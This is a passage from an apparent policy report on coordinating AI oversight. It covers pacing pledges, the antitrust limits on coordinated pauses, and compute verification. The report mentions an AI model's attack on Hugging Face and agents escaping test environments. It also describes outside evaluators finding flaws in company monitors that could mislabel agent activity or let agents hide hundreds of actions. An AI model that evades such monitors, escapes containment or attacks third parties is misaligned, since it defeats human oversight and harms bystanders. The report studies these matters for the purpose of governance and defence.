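| Cross-border notification and exercises | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus an information-sharing agreement or a joint notice | 7 |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling an actual incident | 6 |
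| Deployment controls | A power to suspend or withdraw systems, a recent use of such powers, and rules on approval or reducing risk | 5 |

On this evidence, governments are better at writing standards and attending meetings than at receiving reports or stopping a system. But tier A is harder to reach on some indicators than on others. A country can reach it on standards without enforcing any of them, while tier A on incidents requires a record of having dealt with an incident. A government with a good reporting system but no published cases would therefore not reach tier A on incidents.

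The figure for incident reporting may also overstate current practice. Despite the indicator's name, Tier A does not require a country to collect reports of near misses, so fewer than six countries may collect them.

The study rests on public documents up to 31 August 2026, and the researchers warn that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. Secretive governments therefore tend to score lower than they should. The researchers also chose countries partly for how much information was public, counted directly applicable EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, and included state or provincial rules. The results are useful for spotting common gaps, but not for judging whether a particular regulator would respond when contacted.

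### Seventy approvals

Giving every actor a role becomes a problem if they all have to agree before anything happens. *Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, examines this problem in a federal plan to create jobs in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million for public works and business loans, but three years later it had spent about $3 million.

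*The EDA in Oakland*, a later account, quotes Pressman and Wildavsky's verdict that the causes of the plan's failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". No powerful opponent had blocked the plan. The agency needed numerous approvals from many participants, who then had to keep to their agreements. Pressman and Wildavsky called this "the complexity of joint action".

They counted 70 separate agreements that the plan needed. If each independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 70 succeed is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. If each has a 95% chance, the chance that all succeed is below 3%. With only ten agreements, these chances would rise to about 90% and 60%. If the 70 approvals happen one after another and each takes a week, the whole process takes about 16 months.

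In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) objected that these probabilities have no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case. In practice a refusal is seldom final. If an applicant with a 90% chance of approval can try once more at the same odds, the overall chance rises to 99%. The applicant can also combine approvals. Seven packages of ten approvals, each package with a 99% chance, would all succeed 93% of the time. Some participants also agree because others already have, and Alexander adds that success may even require organisations to depend on each other. The 49% figure therefore illustrates the risk in any arrangement where each party can separately stop the work, but it is not a forecast.

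A coordinated response should have one lead body and few vetoes. Suppose a test finds that a released model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and five agencies must consent before anyone can suspend it. If each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing in time, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. It would be safer to let one agency decide after giving the other four a day to comment.

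A lead body also gives people one place to report concerns. When several agencies could respond to a complaint, each may free ride by leaving it to the others.

Coordinating through one body also saves effort. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a single consortium to coordinate the work of developers, outside evaluators and regulators. If five developers, ten evaluators and five regulators each dealt directly with every organisation in the other two groups, they would need 125 channels, compared with 20 if they all went through a consortium. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also thought that a consortium could direct evaluators to neglected risks, since the evaluators working with the leading labs then seemed to concentrate on the most extreme ones.

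### When overlap helps

Elinor Ostrom, who helped develop the grammar of institutions, distrusted hierarchies. She defended polycentric governance, in which many decision-makers act independently under shared rules and adjust to one another. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge the many small police departments in American cities and suburbs. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments serving similar neighbourhoods and found that small and medium-sized ones generally served residents better than large ones, though larger organisations had the advantage in specialised work such as crime laboratories.

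AI oversight can follow a similar division of work. Testing a frontier model, like running a crime laboratory, takes expensive equipment and rare skills, so a few well-funded institutes should do it. Many smaller bodies can receive complaints and notice harm, since they are closer to the people affected.

Ostrom's case for overlap is compatible with the lesson from Oakland, because adding parties can make a breach easier to find but permission to act harder to get. Suppose three inspectors work independently, and each has a 60% chance of spotting a breach. If any of them can raise the alarm, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three have to spot the breach before the alarm goes off, the chance falls to 0.6³, or about 22%. A drafter should therefore let many bodies raise an alarm and have one body decide what to do about it. More alarms will also mean more false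 ones, which is another reason to give the decision to a body with the expertise to check them.

Overlap helps much less when the overlapping bodies miss the same incidents. The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident that may not cover an agent's escape from a test environment. If all three attorneys general read the definition that way, they will all miss such escapes. A fourth state would add more by writing its own list of reportable near misses than by adopting California's text.

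The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposed a system centred on the United Nations. A year later, the conference described a less centralised starting point, in which countries make their existing rules, test results and emergency procedures work together while keeping different systems of governance. This approach is easier to reconcile with the US government's hostility to global governance, but a developer can still train its most dangerous model in the country with the loosest rules.

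## Agreements among AI companies

Frontier AI developers could try to regulate one another. There are only a handful of them, they know the technology better than any government, and their chief executives can talk without a treaty. Farmers, power companies and chemical manufacturers have tried to regulate themselves, so there is evidence on when self-regulation works.

### Talk, fines and a shared pool

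Elinor Ostrom's best-known book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had run well for generations with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members' duties are in proportion to what they gain.
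3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors watch what members do, and either are members or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repetition or gravity.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the members' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups organise within bigger ones.

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for the principles. The seventh matters because a government can make a private agreement unlawful, and competition law may do that to some agreements between AI companies.

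Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested discussion and penalties in laboratory experiments, reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought promises were only words unless someone could enforce them. Eight students each received 25 tokens a round to invest in a private account with a fixed return or in a shared pool, where the return fell as the group invested more. Each player was tempted to invest more in the pool than was good for the group, as with overfishing. In some sessions the players could talk, and in some they could pay a small fee to fine another player.

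| Condition | Share of the possible gain from the pool | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, after which the group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Communication alone more than doubled the players' gains, even though nothing enforced their agreements. Fines without communication left players worse off, because they spent so much on punishing each other, sometimes in revenge. Groups that talked and then chose their own fines hardly needed them, because their members broke the agreement in only 4% of decisions. The experiment had few groups in each condition, and those that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. The players could also see exactly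 what everyone had invested, whereas AI companies cannot see each other's training runs.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes engineers from other companies to inspect each plant, then grades the plant. The companies' chief executives hear each other's grades at a private annual meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

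INPO also has the backing of a government regulator. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO, which had complained about the plant for years, then told the owner's board that its management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes these events. Its title refers to the companies' motive, which was that another serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply in the 1980s, but the regulator was also tightening its own rules, so it is not known how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

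The chemical industry had a similar shock in 1984, when a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical manufacturers' association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. For more than a decade, the programme had no compulsory outside audit and no explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to join, perhaps for the sake of their reputations.

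But two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds, while toxic pollution from those plants rose by about 16% relative to comparable plants. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies' voluntary agreements will probably do more to stop the theft of models than to protect bystanders such as Hugging Face.

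INPO had inspectors who knew the work, consequences for executives, and the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, none of which Responsible Care had in the years that King and Lenox studied. INPO also had an easier task than AI companies would have. Most of its members were then regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its reactors safely, and nobody asked them to generate less electricity. An agreement to pace AI development would require direct competitors to slow the work they compete on.

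### What AI companies have promised

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The other signatories faced no penalty. A company that set lax thresholds could still claim to comply.

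The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum publishes good practice and funds research, and since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But it does not inspect its members' labs or punish anyone.

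Anthropic made the strictest promise in September 2023, when it committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

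Anthropic's reasoning is sound up to a point, because an unconditional promise can commit a company to slowing down alone, which is its worst outcome. However, Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is large enough to allow a pause, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision not to pause is prudent or an excuse.

Companies do pause work unilaterally when their own systems have just misbehaved. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause in training meant for deployment lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also said in its disclosure of the attack, quoted by Nolan, that it had deactivated and encrypted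 the unreleased research model involved. These steps disrupted OpenAI's work, but they addressed problems in its own systems, and no rival had agreed to pause too.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei proposed something more ambitious on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He was not asking for a moratorium. His plan has three steps:

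1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent outsiders the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to development. Holland & Knight give the example of a checkpoint: a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment tests before its developer trains it further or releases it. The companies could also limit training compute, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.
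3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, replied "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Doing so would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

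Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. He argued that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This argument holds for harm to customers, but not for harm to bystanders such as Hugging Face.

The two firm pledges cover the part of the plan that each company can carry out without its rivals, and neither commits anyone to slow down. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) devotes a section to principles for legislation.

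### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

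- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

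The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor, and each auditor may apply its own standard.

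In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, the accord is a set of norms because it has no "or else", meaning no stated penalty for non-compliance. It specifies who inside a company must do what in more detail than the Seoul commitments. It also adds a board committee, which matters because directors can dismiss a chief executive. But none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, tell the other signatories about a failure, or stop training. The accord is therefore much closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

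The companies and the government have since met, on 3 December, and agreed on dates for some milestones, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Neither deadline has passed yet, but they make the accord easier to judge, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. Congress could make such audits compulsory, but the bipartisan bills that would do so had not become law as of November, according to Tam's *United States*.

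### Promises that depend on each other

A company that fears pacing alone can promise to pace if others do too. Suppose lab A will pace whatever happens. Labs B and C will each pace if at least two others do, D if at least three others do, and E if all four others do. If B, C, D and E wait to see what the others do, only A will slow down, because each of them will see just one other lab pacing.

Suppose the five labs submit these promises to a neutral body, which looks for the largest group whose conditions are all satisfied. Each lab would have four others taking part, so all five promises take effect on the same day. If E refuses to take part, the other four can still go ahead. If D had also made E's participation a condition, D would drop out too, leaving three.

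A conditional pledge removes the fear of being the only one to slow down, so it suits an assurance game, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat once the others have slowed down. The condition also needs to be specified as carefully as the duty. "We will pause if our competitors do" leaves open which competitors count, what they have to stop and who decides whether they have stopped it. A usable version might commit a lab to halting training runs above 10²⁷ operations on the day an auditor confirms that four named companies have halted theirs, and allow it to resume two weeks after the auditor reports a breach.

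Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), with a failed safety test as the trigger. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking out of a closed test environment.
2. When lab A's model fails, A pauses certain work, which could include further training or release.
3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
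4. The labs analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each lab resumes once it meets an agreed safety threshold.

Under the scheme, B is supposed to stop because of something that happened at A. That is reasonable if B uses similar methods and will soon have a similar model, but it is a lot to ask of a company whose own model has just passed. The scheme also gives a lab that is behind a reason to welcome a rival's failure.

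Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a coordinated pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract, hire one auditor to test all their models, or obey a law. A shared auditor could tell one lab to pause without revealing how good another lab's model is. This is an advantage because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, labs cut back on safety when they learned how close their rivals were. The consortium that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed would also have managed such responses. Alaga and Schuett thought competition law was the obstacle that most needed attention.

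### When slowing down together is unlawful

Any company may slow its AI development by itself, and others may follow its example, but an agreement between rivals to slow down may violate Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, are normally unlawful per se, which means that the court will not consider any justification. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and executives who join a per se unlawful agreement risk up to ten years in prison.

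Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a cut in output. A joint safety programme in which each lab sets its own timetable is legally far safer than a promise to slow down together. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have put themselves in a difficult position by stressing the slowdown, when they could have presented common safety procedures with later releases as a side effect.

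Good motives give agreements between competitors only limited protection from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A lab that justified a pact by saying that racing is reckless would be making a similar argument. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints, meaning limits that a legitimate joint project needs. His argument fits a pause tied to a failed test better than it fits a general slowdown.

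In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports their claim that the companies reached an unlawful agreement, largely through Dario Amodei's essay and the public replies to it. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all the companies may ask the government for rules. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Parallel behaviour does not establish one by itself, and a public reply such as "Dario is right" is weak evidence of one.

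European law is, if anything, more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and lists among its examples those that "limit or control" technical development. An agreement is exempt if the parties prove that it brings technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

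In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The two companies and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. An agreement among AI companies to be more careful would be different, but if they agreed on a common level of safety and promised not to exceed it, they would be in much the same position as the carmakers.

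| Agreement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and flaws in models | Low risk if members leave out prices and release plans | Low risk on the same condition |
| Use a common safety test that is open to all | Rule of reason; usually defensible | Usually defensible if members may go further |
| Hold back any model that fails the common test | Uncertain; stronger as part of a joint safety project | Uncertain; the parties may have to prove the four conditions |
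| Cap training compute or agree on release dates | Could be unlawful per se | Probably unlawful unless the parties prove the four conditions |

### What a government could cure

Agency guidance is the quickest remedy. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a statement to reassure companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a useful model for sharing warnings about AI. Similar guidance would not cover an agreement about the pace of development. It would also commit only the agencies, so subscribers and state governments could still sue the companies. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

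The presence of officials when companies make an agreement gives less protection from antitrust law than it seems to. In the 1940 *Socony-Vacuum* case, oil companies pointed out that officials had known about their scheme to prop up prices, but the Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval gave them no immunity. Trump's signature on an accord to slow AI development would therefore not make the slowdown lawful.

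Two US statutes reduce the antitrust risk of some agreements between companies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the companies register. However, an agreement to do less research is unlikely to count as a joint research venture. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, but nobody has tested whether an agreement to slow down AI would qualify. A new statutory exemption could settle whether such agreements are legal in the United States, but it would not bind the European Commission.

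Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson criticized the idea, saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption and welcomed guidance. One preferred regulation in advance, which avoids the antitrust problem because companies that each obey a law don't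 need to agree with one another.

### Would a pact protect the incumbents?

Ferguson's "moat" objection is that established companies would use a safety agreement to keep newcomers out. According to Clubic, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. AI Central describes a subtler mechanism, in which a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model may clear it. One of the Chamber's experts said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

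The objection applies to some pacts much more than others. If the five leading labs slow down and outsiders remain free to continue, the outsiders catch up and the leaders lose their advantage. The leaders benefit when the agreement also binds companies that had no part in writing it, for example through a test that costs $50 million to run, or when only members get access to the best models. It would be a bad sign if a pact's limits bore more heavily on a start-up with one small model than on the companies that drafted it. The drafters can reduce the risk by letting an independent body set the thresholds, admitting any developer on the same terms, and giving the agreement an expiry date.

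## Checking that the parties comply

Verification gives one party confidence, without relying on trust, that another is following a rule. For example, if a lab promises to halt its large training runs once an auditor confirms that four rivals have halted theirs, the auditor needs a way to find out whether they have. In 2026 outside evaluators had more access to AI companies than before, but nobody can yet verify that a government is complying with a limit on training if it is determined to hide a breach.

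### Declared and undeclared activity

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, adapted a framework that nuclear inspectors use. Companies and governments declare what large computing clusters they own and what they do with them. A verifier then has to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as described? A lab might name one set of training data and use another.
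2. Does the declared work follow the rules? A lab might openly deploy a model and hope nobody notices that it skipped a required test.
3. Are the known clusters doing anything else?
4. Does anybody have a large cluster that the verifier doesn't know about?

A violator can choose where to cheat, so strong checks on three questions don't make up for a weak one on the fourth. If the chances of detection are 90%, 90%, 80% and 20%, a well-informed violator has about a 20% chance of being caught.

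The second question also depends on the quality of the tests. A verifier can confirm that a model got a certain score without knowing whether the score means the model is safe.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Most proposals start from computing power because, as Sastry and colleagues argued, outsiders can detect large training runs and few companies can make the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Electricity and algorithms are worse starting points because electricity has too many other uses and a stolen algorithm can be carried on a memory stick.

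Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which spares universities and small firms. This limit also leaves gaps, since someone who already has a dangerous model may need few chips to run or modify it.

A violator could also divide a large training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this if an agreement bans large runs, and think verifiers may have to monitor clusters of about 5,000 chips. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings.

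The clusters that matter also get smaller every year because efficiency improves, the same reason compute thresholds become outdated. If efficiency triples each year, a run that takes 30,000 chips today will take about 3,300 in two years. Baker and colleagues accept that no arrangement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems long enough to prepare defences before everybody has such systems.

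### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a group of similar methods that could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data a chip processes | Chips that their own owner cannot tamper with unnoticed | Basic versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
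| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Devices that both sides have vetted, and readable traffic | Simple taps could fit existing clusters; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Sensors, plus a trusted cluster that repeats some of the work | Methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Regular, protected contact between staff and verifiers | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
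| Interviews | What staff reveal, deliberately or not | Access to staff and an agreed scope for questions | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Capable agencies | In use already, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Chips offer the most detailed evidence of whether the parties comply. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then keep a signed log of everything the chip does. But such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers also can't repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, so flawed chips might have to be replaced. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

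Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to chips already in use. But they give only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing, so their results have a margin of error. A precise system might also need millions of devices.

Using several layers of checks protects against a flaw in any one of them. The human layers also protect the technical ones, since tampering with chips takes engineers, who may disclose it. Developing a large model also involves many people who could disclose a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Those numbers may fall as AI does more of the work, so the human layers could weaken just when the systems become most dangerous.

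The layers of checks are not fully independent, and they add little if they all miss the same breaches. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, for example, could all miss a breach by a small, loyal and closely watched team. Combining one human layer with one technical layer is therefore probably safer than relying on two human layers.

### Which agreements can anyone verify?

In their 2025 Oxford-led report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement states could verify. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers can spread training over small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover.

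| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
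| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Most of the agreements that states could already verify involve giving or sharing something. An international limit on training belongs in the fifth row, and lethal autonomous weapons, an example from the Red Lines campaign, belong in the last. One scheme that Harack and colleagues describe for data centres would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides have inspected, where programs could check confidential material.

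Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement made at short notice. They concede that the vast majority of their methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, a government that can't trust location data from a chip can send someone to count the chips. The two positions are compatible, because inspectors could do a lot immediately if governments let them in, but Harack and colleagues assume that governments will want to keep their most sensitive sites closed.

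### One claim from start to finish

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives some examples of claims that a developer might have to prove. One is that a cluster is "only being used for inference and not training", meaning that it runs existing models and creates no new ones. Suppose a company makes this claim about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 90 days. A check could go as follows:

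1. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The company declares which models it will run and gives a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Technicians restrict the wiring. Groups of, say, 128 chips keep fast links to one another but get only slow links to everything else. Text answers are small enough for the slow links, while the updates that chips exchange during a large training run are not.
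3. A device at the cluster's connection to the outside world records fingerprints of all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for one. The company keeps the traffic itself and cannot later change it without breaking the match.
4. The verifier picks some answers at random and has a trusted cluster produce them again from the same model and the same inputs.
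5. The verifier compares the declared work with the cluster's power use to see whether it accounts for the chips' time.

The fourth step catches false entries. If the company has misreported 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one misreported answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the cluster produced a million answers or a trillion. If the company has misreported only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the verifier needs a sample of about 3,000 to bring it back to 95%.

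Repeating a calculation on different equipment can give slightly different results because of rounding, so the method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) accepts any result within a set tolerance. Tightening the tolerance makes cheating harder but causes more false alarms. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a way to avoid this tradeoff on Nvidia hardware. If the operator avoids one class of functions and records a few details, such as how many requests the chips handled together, the verifier can reproduce each answer exactly. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could then do the checking, however large the cluster.

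The fifth step matters because sampling the declared answers can't detect work that the company left out. At 40% of their top speed, the 10,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the power readings leave 5% of that unexplained, the gap is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same 5% is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to hide a run that the EU would regulate. Larger clusters therefore need more accurate meters or greater reliance on the wiring limits.

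The company's secrets stay in the trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, so it knows they run the agreed test. Because the company controls everything that leaves the room, it knows the verifier gets little more than a pass or a fail. The verifier's staff don't have to read customers' messages or copy the model.

False alarms will still happen. Suppose a monthly check catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags an honest cluster 1% of the time. If one cluster in 1,000 is cheating, only about 8% of the alarms are real, so a government that treated the first alarm as proof would usually punish an honest party. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the cluster, the chance that it is cheating rises to about 89%. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous result should first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then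 demand a narrow use of more intrusive checks.

The claim that a cluster is only running an existing model could also be true when the cluster is used for part of a model's training or for automated AI research. In reinforcement learning, a model answers huge numbers of practice problems, and the developer updates it according to the results. A company could produce the answers in this cluster and update the model in another. Using AI agents to do AI research also only requires running an existing model. For an agreement about automated research, a more useful example from Amodo is the claim that the model a company uses for its own research is a particular one that has passed certain tests.

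### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

People can check compliance without new hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside assessment that compares a developer's practices with relevant standards and verifies its safety and security claims. Auditors need secure access to the company's unpublished information to do both. Until this year, most outside evaluators only sent questions to a model over the internet. They could learn how the model behaved, but not how the company used it or whether anyone was monitoring it.

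Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, can look into both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could make the system mislabel the agents' activity and so probably miss it. METR thought an outsider without knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have had little chance of spotting that weakness.

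METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Separately, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators did not check the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

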